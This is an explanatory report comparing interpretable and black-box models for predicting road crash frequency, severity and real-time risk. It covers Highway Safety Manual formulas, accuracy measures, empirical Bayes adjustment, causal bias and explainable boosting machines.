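# Interpretable and black-box models for predicting road crashes and other dangers: what transparency costs in accuracy

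## Prediction tasks, types of model and measures of accuracy

A crash prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses records of past crashes to estimate how many crashes a road will have, how serious the injuries in a crash will be, or whether a crash is about to happen. Road agencies use such models when they decide which junctions to rebuild or when to lower a speed limit. Hospitals use the same kinds of model to estimate a patient's risk of disease, and hazard services use them for floods, earthquakes and storms. Some of these models are interpretable, so a person can follow and check their working. Others are black boxes, either because they are too complicated to follow or because their owners keep the working secret. Many researchers expect an agency to lose accuracy if it chooses an interpretable model over a black box. Whether it does, and how much, depends on the task,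 the models compared and the measure of accuracy.

### Three tasks in road safety

*Advances, challenges, and future research needs in machine learning-based crash prediction models* (Ali, Hussain and Haque, 2023) divides the field into predicting crash frequency, predicting crash severity and predicting crashes in real time. These tasks differ so much in their data and in the decisions they inform that a finding about one is weak evidence about another.

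Crash frequency models predict a count, usually the number of crashes per year at one site, meaning a junction or a stretch of road with uniform features. The traditional tool is the safety performance function, a regression formula that turns traffic volume, road geometry and type of traffic control into an expected number of crashes. According to TxDOT's *5.3.4 HSM Part C*, guidance from the Texas Department of Transportation on the US Highway Safety Manual, researchers developed these formulas from data on similar sites across the country. The prediction is therefore distinct from the site's own crash history, and Transportation Pooled Fund (2024) calls the two "predicted" and "observed" crash frequency. Agencies use the predictions in network screening, in which an agency reviews its whole network and ranks sites by how far it could reduce crashes at each (TxDOT, *5.3 AASHTO’s Highway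 Safety Manual (HSM)*). The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) recommends screening partly because it helps an agency document and justify its priorities.

Crash severity models predict how bad the injuries are in a crash that has already happened. The unit is one crash, or one person in it. In *Effects of 5D built environment and non-built-environment factors on injury crash risk*, Li, Zhang and Cao (2026) explain that their model of 9,743 crashes in the Chinese city of Changsha estimates whether a recorded crash injured someone, not how often crashes occur on a road. Severity matters when choosing a road safety treatment, because a treatment can reduce one type of crash and increase another. If the two types differ in how severe their injuries typically are, comparing crash counts misjudges the treatment, which is why FHWA published estimates of cost per crash by type and severity.

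The injury classes come from official definitions. The US guideline reproduced in Utah Highway Safety Office's *Injury Severity Levels from Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes and Harmful Event* counts an injury as fatal if the person dies within 30 days, and FHWA requires state databases to use a single definition of "suspected serious injury". Most crash records come from police officers at the scene, and they contain errors and gaps. Skaug, Nojoumian and colleagues (2025), in *Road Crash Analysis and Modeling*, report that many crashes never reach the database, especially those of motorcyclists, cyclists and young people; that one study found wrong locations in about a third of reports; and that another, which compared police and medical assessments, found overestimated injuries in 45% to 90% of cases. Such errors limit the accuracy of any model, interpretable or black-box. *Predicting and Explaining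 Traffic Crash Severity Through Crash Feature Selection* (2025) describes the scarcity of large datasets as another major limitation of the field, since most severity studies use between 10,000 and 100,000 records and only a few use more than a million.

Real-time crash prediction estimates the risk of a crash on one section of road over the next few minutes. *Real-time crash prediction models*, by Hossain, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, reviews 78 studies from 2003 to 2018. Most took their data from loop detectors, sensors at fixed points on the road that record the number of vehicles, their speed and how much of the time a vehicle is over the sensor. A typical study compares readings from five to ten minutes before each crash with readings from the same detectors when there was no crash nearby, for example at the same hour on the same weekday. Many researchers leave out the last five minutes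 before a crash because its reported time is often slightly wrong. An operator who trusted the forecast could lower a variable speed limit, hold back traffic at an on-ramp or put up a warning on a message sign. Crashes are rare, and only 30 of the studies had samples larger than 500. Researchers also choose how many crash-free periods to include, so the proportion of crashes in their data is artificial. Ali and colleagues list poor selection of these periods among the field's known weaknesses.

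### Types of model

The main types run roughly as follows, from the most readable to the least.

- A rule list is a short series of if-then statements, and a small decision tree is the same idea drawn as branches. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints a complete model for predicting re-arrest that has three rules about age, sex and earlier offences.
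- A points score gives each risk factor a whole number of points, and the total indicates the risk. Doctors have developed hundreds of them.
- Linear regression predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of the inputs. Logistic regression uses the same sum for a probability p, through log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, so that each weight b shows how one input x shifts the odds.
- A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weighted input with a curve, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, which an analyst can draw and inspect. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM built from decision trees that can also include a limited number of interactions, cases where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.
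- A tree ensemble combines the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. Random forests, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the usual ones in crash research.
- A deep network passes the inputs through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, often with millions of weights. It is the normal choice for images and text.

A model's type alone does not determine whether it is readable. SLDS LMU's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, points out that a linear model with very many features and interactions is hard to read, as is a very deep decision tree. Rudin thinks no single definition of interpretability can serve every field, but suggests sparsity as a useful guide for tabular data because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

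Rudin also separates two senses of "black box". A function can be too complicated for anyone to understand, as deep networks tend to be, or it can be proprietary. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the formula if the company published it. But a LightGBM model with a thousand trees would remain a black box even if a road agency published every line, because it would still be too complicated to understand.

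When a model is too complex to follow, researchers often add an explanation of its predictions, produced by a second method after training. The most common such method in crash research is SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each input. An interpretable model serves as its own explanation, whereas an added one can match a black box's outputs while misdescribing how it reached them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce most of the predictions even though race is not an input.

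Crash papers regularly blur this distinction. Li and colleagues subtitle their paper "An interpretable machine learning analysis", but they use SHAP to interpret a CatBoost model. Le (2026), in *Safety-oriented and explainable machine learning for KSI crash risk prediction*, writes that SHAP ensures the interpretability of a LightGBM model. *From Canopy to Collision* (2026), on crashes into trees, and *Semantic4Safety* (2025), on street images, also use SHAP for interpretability. Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026), in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, collected published definitions and found that some authors treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, so a reader who sees "interpretable" in the title of a crash paper should check which model made the predictions.

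### Measures of accuracy

Suppose 160 of 1,000 crashes are severe. A "never-severe" model labels every crash as mild. A "flagging" model marks 200 crashes as severe, and 80 of those are.

| | Never-severe model | Flagging model |
|---|---|---|
| Severe crashes found | 0 | 80 |
| Severe crashes missed | 160 | 80 |
| False alarms | 0 | 120 |
| Mild crashes labelled mild | 840 | 720 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 80% |
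| Recall | 0 | 0.5 |
| Precision | undefined | 0.4 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.44 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.68 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a model labels correctly. Recall is the share of severe crashes that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged crashes that are severe. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 crashes, and 40% of the flagged crashes are severe, compared with 10% of the other 800. An agency can act on that difference. A model that labels every crash as not severe would have higher accuracy but be useless, because its output is the same for every crash.

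Accuracy is higher for the wrong model here because it gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed severe crash. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, instead weigh the harms and benefits of the decision. For women with an ovarian tumour, doctors often recommend advanced surgery once the probability of cancer reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated. A threshold t implies that the harm of one false alarm is w = t/(1 − t) times the benefit of one correct alarm, and the net benefit of a model is (correct alarms − w × false alarms) divided by the number of cases. For the flagging model this is (80 − 120w)/1,000, which is better than the never-severe model's zero when w is below two thirds, and better than the (160 − 840w)/1,000 from flagging every crash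 when w is above one ninth. An agency that would accept at most one false alarm for each severe crash found (w = 1) should therefore flag nothing, while one that would accept two (w = 1/2) should use the flagging model.

Accuracy can also mislead in real data. In *RaX-Crash* (2025), an XGBoost model of injuries in city crashes was 79.0% accurate but found none of the fatal cases. Giving the rare classes extra weight during training lowered accuracy to 78.3% and raised recall for fatal cases to only 0.077. Le studied 503,475 British crashes, of which 23.3% killed or seriously injured someone. At Le's chosen threshold, the model finds 60.5% of these severe crashes with a precision of 0.328. Those figures imply an accuracy of about 62%, against 76.7% for labelling every crash slight. The same model finds 86.7% of the severe crashes at a threshold of 0.20, but only 34.9% at 0.50. Two models'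 recall figures are therefore hard to compare unless their precision, or the number of alarms, is similar.

F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall). It is popular for rare outcomes, but Van Calster and colleagues found that it was the only one of 32 measures to fail both of their tests. The first test is that the true probabilities should give the best expected score, and the second is that a measure should either be purely statistical or take proper account of costs. F1 also depends on which class is called positive. If "mild" is the positive class, the never-severe model has an F1 of 0.91 and the flagging model 0.88, which reverses their ranking.

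AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen severe crash above a randomly chosen mild one, with ties counting half. It requires no threshold, and a model gains nothing by always predicting the common class. In the Changsha data, the precision and recall that Li and colleagues report imply that about 90.7% of crashes caused injury, so a model that always predicted injury would be 90.7% accurate. Their CatBoost model was 91.2% accurate using only road design and surroundings. Adding weather, lighting and other circumstances raised its accuracy only slightly, to 93.8%, but raised its AUC substantially, from 0.774 to 0.941. Some crash researchers, including Le, warn that AUC makes models of rare events look better than they are. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, though they accept that no AUC value can show that a model is useful.

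AUC depends only on ranking, so it does not reveal whether probabilities are all too high or too low. Such errors show up in calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the event happens. If the flagging model gives its 200 flagged crashes a probability of 0.4 and the other 800 a probability of 0.1, it is calibrated, and its probabilities add up to the correct total of 160. If it gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the AUC stays at 0.68 but the expected total doubles to 320.

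The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. The calibrated version of the flagging model scores 0.120 and the inflated version 0.160. Predicting the base rate of 0.16 for every crash scores 0.134, so the inflated version is worse than using no model. Le presents a Brier score of 0.190 as a sign of reliable probabilities, but predicting the base rate of 23.3% for every British crash would score 0.179, and a calibrated model cannot score worse than that.

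Crash counts need other measures. If four junctions have 0, 1, 2 and 5 crashes and a model predicts 1, 1, 2 and 4, the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors, is 0.5 crashes. R-squared is the share of the variation between sites that the model accounts for. In this example it is 1 − 2/14 = 0.86, where 2 is the sum of the squared errors and 14 is the sum of the squared differences between each count and the average. Predicting the average of two crashes everywhere would give an R-squared of 0. Mean absolute error can mislead when more than half of the sites have no crash in a year, because predicting zero everywhere then gives a lower error than any other single number but does not help in choosing a site.

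### The question in precise form

A claim that interpretable models are less accurate means little unless it specifies the measure of accuracy, the models being compared and the decision the predictions will inform. The examples above show how much the result depends on the measure. The choice of models matters as much, because any black box looks good beside a weak interpretable model. Rudin asks whether anyone would think it fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. The useful comparison is between the best interpretable model and the best black box that analysts can build from the same data with similar effort, preferably with both tested on data from a later year or another region. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods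 are on the same problem.

Which errors matter most depends on the decision the model supports. An agency with money to treat 50 junctions a year needs the right 50 at the top of its list, and a better R-squared does not help if the improvement comes from quiet rural roads. For severity, the natural test is how many severe crashes a model finds at a tolerable number of false alarms. In real-time prediction, false alarms far outnumber correct warnings because crashes are rare. A model might catch 80% of crashes and raise a false alarm in 5% of periods without a crash. In a research sample with four crash-free periods for each crash, its precision is 0.8. On a road where one period in 10,000 ends in a crash, the same model gives about 625 false warnings for every crash it catches.

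## How road agencies use simple models, and why they prefer them

The Highway Safety Manual is the main US guide to predicting crash frequency. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) published it in 2010 and added methods for freeways and ramps in 2014. Work on combining newer research into a second edition began in 2015, according to the National Academies' *Quantitative Safety Analyses for Highway Applications* (2025). FHWA's *HSM Implementation Pooled Fund Study* (2026) records that AASHTO let a contractor use a working draft in spring 2026. Caltrans' *Highway Safety Manual 2nd Edition (HSM2) Implementation* (2026) still described the second edition as forthcoming that May, so the first edition remained current in mid-2026.

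### A worked example on a rural road

For a rural road with one lane in each direction, the Highway Safety Manual's *Predictive Method for Rural Two-Lane Two-Way Roads*, in the first edition's draft of April 2009, gives this safety performance function:

crashes per year = daily traffic × length in miles × 365 × 10⁻⁶ × e^(−0.312)

The first four terms give the segment's annual traffic in millions of vehicle-miles. The last term, e^(−0.312), equals 0.732 and is the number of crashes per million vehicle-miles. With 10,000 vehicles a day, a one-mile segment carries 3.65 million vehicle-miles a year, so the formula predicts 2.67 crashes. It excludes crashes caused by junctions, which have their own formulas, and the manual warns against using it far above 17,800 vehicles a day.

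That prediction is for a road in "base conditions", which include a straight, level route, 12-foot lanes, 6-foot paved shoulders and no lighting. For any other road, the analyst multiplies it by a crash modification factor for each feature that differs. Suppose the segment has 10-foot lanes and 4-foot shoulders. The manual's factor for 10-foot lanes on a road this busy is 1.30, but it applies only to the kinds of crash that lane width affects, such as running off the road or hitting an oncoming car. These make up 57.4% of all crashes, so the factor for all crashes is 1 + 0.30 × 0.574 = 1.172. The same calculation converts the manual's factor for 4-foot shoulders from 1.15 to 1.086.

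| Step | Calculation | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Base conditions | 3.65 × 0.732 | 2.67 |
| 10-foot lanes | 2.67 × 1.172 | 3.13 |
| 4-foot shoulders | 3.13 × 1.086 | 3.40 |
| Combined with 18 recorded crashes in three years | 0.29 × 3.40 + 0.71 × 6.00 | 5.24 |

The lane factor also depends on traffic. Below 400 vehicles a day, it is only 1.02 for 10-foot lanes, so this simple method includes an interaction, which an engineer can read from a table. Another multiplier, the calibration factor, adjusts the formula to local conditions. It is the number of crashes recorded at a sample of local sites divided by the number predicted for them. The example assumes that it is 1.

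The last row of the table adds the segment's own crash record. Suppose the police recorded 18 crashes there in three years, but the formula predicts 10.2. Part of the excess may come from something permanent that the formula leaves out, such as a poor view of oncoming traffic, and part may be bad luck. A site with unusually many crashes in one period tends to have fewer in the next even if nobody changes anything, an effect called regression to the mean. An agency that rebuilt the worst sites of the past three years could therefore credit its work with a fall in crashes that would have happened anyway.

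The Highway Safety Manual's *Part C / Predictive Methods Appendix* (2009) deals with this through the empirical Bayes method, which takes a weighted average of the prediction and the record:

expected = w × predicted + (1 − w) × observed, where w = 1/(1 + k × predicted)

Here "predicted" is the total for the whole period, and k, the overdispersion parameter, measures how much similar sites differ. For these segments k is 0.236 divided by the length in miles. The weight is therefore 1/(1 + 0.236 × 10.2) = 0.29, and the expected number is 15.7 crashes in three years, or 5.2 a year. On a quieter road the crash record counts for much less. A one-mile segment in base conditions with 1,000 vehicles a day is predicted to have 0.8 crashes in three years, so the weight is 0.84. If three crashes happened there, the expected number is only about 1.15.

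The method makes sense only while a site's past record still helps predict its future crashes. The manual therefore excludes projects that move much of a road to a new alignment, and junctions where the agency changes the number of legs or the type of traffic control.

### Why crash counts need the negative binomial model

The parameter k comes from negative binomial regression, the type of model behind these formulas. A simpler model for counts, Poisson regression, assumes that their variance equals their mean. Crash counts vary more than that, because two segments with the same traffic, lanes and shoulders still differ in ways that nobody recorded. The negative binomial model allows for this in two steps. Each site has its own long-run average, equal to the formula's prediction μ times a random multiplier with mean 1 and variance k. The yearly counts then vary around that average as a Poisson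 model assumes. The total variance is

variance = μ + kμ²

For the example segment, the negative binomial model has a mean μ of 10.2 crashes in three years, a variance of 10.2 + 24.6 = 34.8 and a standard deviation of 5.9. Under a Poisson model, the standard deviation would be 3.2. A record of 18 crashes is 2.4 standard deviations above the prediction under the Poisson model, which looks like strong evidence that the site is unusual, but only 1.3 under the negative binomial.

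The same formula gives the empirical Bayes weight on the prediction, μ/(μ + kμ²). This is the share of the variance that comes from chance, here 10.2/34.8 = 0.29. When chance accounts for most of the variance, as on the quiet road, the record is weak evidence about the site, so the prediction gets most of the weight.

Negative binomial regression normally predicts the logarithm of the count, so each input has a multiplying effect. For a rural junction where a minor road meets a major one at a stop sign, the manual's formula is

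crashes per year = exp(−9.86 + 0.79 × ln(major-road traffic) + 0.49 × ln(minor-road traffic))

Doubling the major-road traffic multiplies the prediction by 2^0.79, an increase of 73%. Doubling the minor-road traffic raises it by 40%.

The manual lets agencies develop their own formulas but advises them to use a technique that estimates the overdispersion parameter, k. It warns that a model that ignores overdispersion or does not fit the rest of the method "will not be useful". This favours regression over machine-learning methods such as tree ensembles, which usually produce a count without k. An analyst could estimate k for a tree ensemble's predictions, but this would take a separate step.

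These models remain in use as newer data becomes available. *Develop a Real-Time Decision Support Tool for Urban Roadway Safety Improvements* (Das, Liu and colleagues, 2026), produced for the Texas Department of Transportation, added driving speeds and weather to safety performance functions for city roads. Its monthly models use the negative binomial-Lindley distribution, a variant of the negative binomial that suits data with many zeros.

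### Injury odds and star ratings

Crash severity is usually a matter of categories rather than counts, and logistic regression is the simplest readable model for it. Consider an invented set of 2,000 drivers in recorded crashes. Of the 1,400 who wore a seat belt, 86 had severe injuries. Of the 600 who did not, 108 had. A logistic regression with seat-belt use as its only input gives

log(p/(1 − p)) = −1.52 − 1.21 × belt

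where p is the probability of severe injury and "belt" is 1 for drivers who wore one and 0 for the rest. Raising e to the power of a weight turns it into an odds ratio, so the odds ratio for belts is e^(−1.21) = 0.30. The odds of severe injury are 70% lower for belted drivers. Odds are not probabilities, however. The probabilities here are 6.1% with a belt and 18% without, a reduction of 66%, and the gap between the two ways of counting widens as the outcome becomes more common. In a model with several inputs, each odds ratio compares drivers who are alike on all the others.

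Some readable models need no crash records from the road they rate. The International Road Assessment Programme (iRAP), a charity, rates roads from one star for the most dangerous to five for the safest. Trained coders record more than 50 features of each 100-metre stretch, often from video. For each type of crash, such as running off the road, the method multiplies factors for the crash's likelihood, its severity, traffic speed and traffic volume. It then adds the results for all crash types to get a score, which determines the rating. For people in cars, a score below 2.5 earns five stars and a score of 22.5 or more earns one. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have separate ratings. An engineer can trace a poor rating to, for example, trees beside a fast bend, and recalculate it with a barrier in place. Although engineers can read the factors, some may be incorrect, which would make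 the rating less accurate.

### Reasons for preferring simple models

Most of the evidence about why agencies prefer these models comes from manuals, official guidance and academic argument. These sources explain how the methods took their current form, but they do not measure how many engineers prefer the models for each reason, or whether people trust a model more when they can read it.

The best-supported reason agencies prefer simple models is that they take little data and work to use. Mannering, Bhat and colleagues (2020), in *Big Data, Traditional Data and the Tradeoffs between Prediction and Causality*, criticise traditional safety models but grant that they need little data and are easy to apply. The base formula for a rural segment needs only its length and daily traffic. FHWA describes seven ways of assessing safety, from a site visit to the full empirical Bayes estimate, and notes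 that the more complex methods are more reliable but require more staff time. A predictive tool with many inputs takes more work. For the one in IIHS's *Safe System Case Study*, Montgomery County in Maryland and its university partners assembled 170 variables on road segments and 282 on intersections.

Many agencies lack statistical skills as well as data. The Highway Safety Manual describes its users as mostly engineers and planners without formal training in statistics, who could not build a model for each project and would not want to spend the time. Even regression is hard for some agencies. FHWA's *safety data* page describes SPF-R, a free program that automates the development of safety performance functions. It is meant for states that had not adopted newer methods because they found this step difficult. Some users also had trouble running the program's code, so there is now a version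 that works in a web browser. Agencies that have these difficulties are unlikely to maintain a tree ensemble without outside help.

People can also check a simple model by hand. FHWA's *Alternative Calculations for Select Example Problems* works through several cases with printed equations, including one that documents a design decision for a sharp curve on a rural road. In another case, the model predicts 12.8 crashes a year at an existing junction. Adding left-turn lanes multiplies this by 0.52, which gives 6.66. Predicted crashes on the approach roads rise slightly, from 4.31 to 4.53, but the total still falls from 17.11 to 11.19. A reviewer who doubts the result can redo each step and see which factor produces most of the benefit.

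Checking of this kind exposed an error, or at least an inconsistency, in the manual's April 2009 draft. The formula for rural junctions with traffic lights has a constant of −5.13, but the worked example of calibration in the appendix uses −5.73 for the same type of junction. Because e^0.6 is 1.82, the formula predicts 82% more crashes than the example. The example compares 43 recorded crashes with 45.6 predicted ones and gets a calibration factor of 0.94. With −5.13, the factor would be about 0.52. Anyone with a calculator can find this because the draft prints both constants. Rudin makes a related argument about the secret COMPAS score, where typing errors in the inputs can affect decisions and are hard for outsiders to notice.

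The strongest reason to prefer a simple model is that it gives a separate, readable effect for each countermeasure. Agencies need to know what to build as well as where crashes will happen. Mannering and colleagues give the example of an engineer who wants to know the effect of widening a shoulder from 4 feet to 6 feet on a particular rural road. On the manual's example segment, this change lowers the factor from 1.086 to 1, so crashes fall by 8%. That is 0.27 fewer crashes a year based on the formula's prediction, or 0.42 fewer based on the empirical Bayes estimate. An agency can compare that reduction with the cost of the work. A black box can also predict crashes for each width, but it does not give a fixed number that engineers can compare with earlier studies of wider shoulders.

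Agencies must also defend their choices to the public and sometimes in court. Justifying priorities is one of FHWA's reasons for network screening, and a printed formula makes that easier. There is less evidence that the risk of lawsuits favors simple models. According to the National Academies, the researchers who prepared the manual's second edition wrote a guide to its wording so that the text would not accidentally create legal liability. This shows that the profession worries about lawsuits, but the guide concerns the manual's wording rather than the type of model. US federal law also bars people who sue for damages from using safety data that agencies compiled to identify dangerous sites, whether the agency used a readable formula or a black box. The Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003).

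### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic (Annex III). A safety component performs a safety function, or would endanger people or property if it failed. Software that lowers speed limits when it predicts a crash fits this definition well. A model that an agency uses once a year to rank junctions for rebuilding fits it less well, because traffic continues as before if the model fails.

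Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metric used, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, the arrangements for human oversight and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. A developer could meet these duties without an interpretable model, by using a well-documented black box with an added explanation, although the general wording leaves room for dispute about how much explanation is enough.

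People affected by a decision have fewer rights in road traffic than in most other high-risk areas. Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions about them, but it expressly excludes the Annex III category that contains road traffic.

Under the Act as adopted, the high-risk duties start on 2 August 2026. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would delay the start, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems listed in Annex III, so an agency should check the date in the current consolidated text. The Highway Safety Manual is professional guidance rather than law, but its conditions on overdispersion and compatibility restrict the choice of model more than Article 13 does.

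### Readable coefficients and causal effects

A separate estimate for each countermeasure is valuable only if it captures a causal effect, meaning that crashes or injuries would change by that amount if the agency changed the road. Mannering and colleagues argue that traditional safety models often do not capture causal effects, mainly because crash records do not describe a random sample of drivers.

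One of their examples is a mountain pass in winter. A model of recorded crashes may find that deep snow goes with more severe injuries. But some drivers stay at home or travel another way when it snows, and those who still cross the pass may take more risks than most. The coefficient for snow then mixes the effect of the snow with the effect of who is driving in it. An agency that read it as the effect of snow alone could overestimate how much ploughing would help.

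Seat belts raise a similar difficulty because people who do not wear them may also drive more aggressively, which leads to worse injuries. To see how much this matters, suppose that half of the 2,000 drivers in the invented data are careful and half are aggressive, and that the police do not record who is which.

| Drivers | Number | Severe injuries | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, belted | 900 | 36 | 4% |
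| Careful, unbelted | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| Aggressive, belted | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Aggressive, unbelted | 500 | 100 | 20% |

A belt halves the risk in both groups. The regression gave a reduction of 66% because most of the unbelted drivers were aggressive. Its predictions are right on average, since 18% of unbelted drivers in these crashes had severe injuries. The error appears when an agency uses the model to plan a seat-belt campaign. The regression implies that belts would have prevented 71 severe injuries among the 600 unbelted drivers, but the true figure is 54. A tree ensemble trained on the same records would make the same mistake, and SHAP would attribute the difference to belts.

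Econometricians have methods for this problem. One is to model seat-belt use and injury together and let the unexplained parts of the two be correlated, which can separate the effect of the belt from the effect of the kind of driver who wears one. Mannering and colleagues call these endogeneity models. Heterogeneity models are a related group that lets the effect of an input vary from one crash or road to another, to allow for factors that nobody recorded. The paper compares both with three other approaches:

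| Approach | Data | Prediction | Insight into causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional regression, as in the manual | Modest and widely available | Limited | Limited |
| Endogeneity and heterogeneity models | Very detailed | Better than traditional models, but complex to apply | Better than traditional models |
| Data-driven methods, including machine learning | Any size, including very large | High | Low |
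| Causal-inference models | Usually time series rather than single crashes | Weak | High, if nothing else changed over the period |

Mannering and colleagues based this ranking on judgement and did not run the four approaches on the same data. It still weakens the case for simple models, because they judge traditional regression weak at both predicting crashes and identifying their causes. They add that its supporters usually check its predictions against total counts and seldom against crashes in later years. But agencies can use traditional regression, and it has had a measurable effect on road safety practice.

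The size of the bias is uncertain. Careful drivers may avoid dangerous curves, which would make the curves look worse than they are, but Mannering and colleagues knew of no study that had measured this. The direction is also uncertain, because drivers who crash often may have mostly minor crashes. Mannering and colleagues consider the problem more serious when the factor being studied is itself a choice, as when drivers decide whether to wear seat belts or engineers decide where to put lighting. If engineers light the most dangerous junctions first, a simple comparison can make lighting look useless or even harmful.

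A readable coefficient makes this kind of error easier to discuss. An engineer who sees a coefficient that implies lighting increases crashes will suspect the data, whereas a black box could contain the same pattern without anyone noticing. But the engineer has to know something about roads to be suspicious, and an error in the expected direction, like the one in the seat belt coefficient, would not raise suspicion.

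An agency can tolerate some of this when ranking sites, because a model can predict accurately even when it has the causes wrong. But its predictions stay accurate only while the mix of drivers stays the same. Mannering and colleagues suggest that newer cars with advanced safety features may make drivers more confident in bad weather. If careful drivers then cross the mountain pass in snow more often, a model fitted to the old mix could predict too many severe injuries, even though its formula is still readable.

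## When a simple model must lose accuracy and when it need not

An interpretable model loses accuracy when its form cannot match the pattern in the data. Interactions are a common cause. Suppose the risk of severe injury in a set of crashes depends on speed and lighting as follows:

| | Lit | Unlit |
|---|---|---|
| Slow road | 5% | 10% |
| Fast road | 10% | 40% |

A logistic regression with one weight for speed and one for darkness multiplies the odds of severe injury by a fixed amount for each hazard. The odds are 1/19 on slow, lit roads and 1/9 on roads with one hazard, so each hazard multiplies them by 19/9, or 2.11. If the records contain very few crashes on fast, unlit roads, the other three kinds of road determine the weights, and the model has to extrapolate to odds of 1/9 × 19/9 = 0.235. That is a risk of 19%, less than half the true risk.

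One extra term corrects the error:

log(p/(1 − p)) = −2.94 + 0.75 × fast + 0.75 × unlit + 1.04 × fast × unlit

The product is 1 on fast, unlit roads and 0 everywhere else. An engineer can still read from the formula that darkness multiplies the odds by 2.1 on slow roads and by 6 on fast ones.

Without the product, the model still ranks the four types of road correctly, so its AUC is no lower. But it would mislead an agency deciding where to install lights. If the relationship is causal, lighting the fast roads would prevent 30 severe injuries per 100 crashes there, but the model predicts only nine. More data helps only partly. With equal numbers of crashes on all four types of road, the best fit without the product gives risks of 3%, 12%, 12% and 38%. These are nearly right for the worst roads, but too low for the safest ones and too high for those with one hazard.

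Leaving out an interaction can also destroy a model's ranking of crashes by risk. Suppose a city has one signal plan for busy hours and another for quiet hours, and often runs the wrong one. A quarter of its crashes fall into each combination of plan and hour. The risk of severe injury is 10% when the plan suits the hour and 30% when it does not. The average risk is then 20% under either plan and at either time of day. A model that adds up separate effects therefore predicts 20% for every crash and has an AUC of 0.5. Adding a product term for plan and hour raises the AUC to 0.66, the highest possible with these two inputs.

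Whether a pattern counts as an interaction depends on the scale. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of log(x₁²x₃), which contains a product but equals the sum 2 log(x₁) + log(x₃). The Highway Safety Manual multiplies its factors together, so taking logarithms also turns them into a sum. The manual needs an explicit interaction only where a factor depends on another variable, as the lane-width factor depends on traffic.

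### Why analysts miss these patterns

An engineer who suspects that darkness matters more on fast roads can add the product of darkness and speed to the model by hand. Knowing which products to add is difficult. A dataset with 52 inputs, about as many as iRAP's coders record, has 1,326 possible pairs and 22,100 possible triples. If an analyst tested every pair at the usual 5% significance level and none of the interactions were real, about 66 would appear significant by chance.

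There are also fewer crashes to learn from as a combination includes more hazards. If three hazards each occur in 10% of crashes, independently of one another, only about ten crashes in 10,000 involve all three. A tree ensemble searches for such combinations automatically, because each branch splits the cases that earlier branches have separated, but it can mistake chance for a pattern when a combination is that rare.

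Even without interactions, a linear model can lose accuracy when risk follows a curve or changes at a threshold. A linear or logistic regression assumes that each extra year of a driver's age shifts the prediction by the same amount. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, knows of no model in criminal justice or healthcare for which a straight line in age would be appropriate. Suppose equal numbers of young, middle-aged and old drivers have severe-injury risks of 20%, 10% and 20%. The best straight line through these risks is flat, so its AUC is 0.5, while a model that gave each group its own risk would reach 0.58. An analyst who noticed the curve could fix the problem by dividing age into bands. Newer interpretable models find the bands or curves automatically.

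### Generalized additive models and explainable boosting machines

Hastie and Tibshirani introduced GAMs in the 1980s, according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025). A GAM fits a separate curve to each input, so it would recover all the accuracy lost in the driver-age example, and it can also represent a sudden jump in risk at some level of traffic. It recovers none in the signal-plan example, because it only adds the curves together and so cannot represent an effect of one input that depends on another.

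The explainable boosting machine adds a way of finding interactions. *Explainable Boosting Machine*, part of the documentation for the open-source package InterpretML, describes fitting the model in two stages, first the curves for individual variables and then the interactions between pairs.

1. The software starts with the same prediction for every site and calculates each site's error.
2. It grows a tiny decision tree on those errors, using only one input. The tree might divide sites at 20,000 vehicles a day and find that the busier ones have two more crashes than predicted, on average, and the quieter ones have one fewer.
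3. It adds a small fraction of that correction. At InterpretML's default learning rate of 0.04, busy sites gain 0.08 crashes and quiet ones lose 0.04.
4. It recalculates the errors, moves to the next input and goes round all the inputs repeatedly, for up to 25,000 rounds by default. It stops earlier if the predictions for held-back data no longer improve.
5. It adds up all the small trees for each input. The total is a table that gives a contribution for every value of that input, which an analyst can draw as a curve.

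The small steps matter when inputs are correlated. If the software fitted traffic completely before it considered the number of lanes, it would attribute the effects of both to traffic. Fitting the inputs in turn, in small steps, makes their order unimportant. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) explains that restricting each tree to one input keeps interactions out at this stage.

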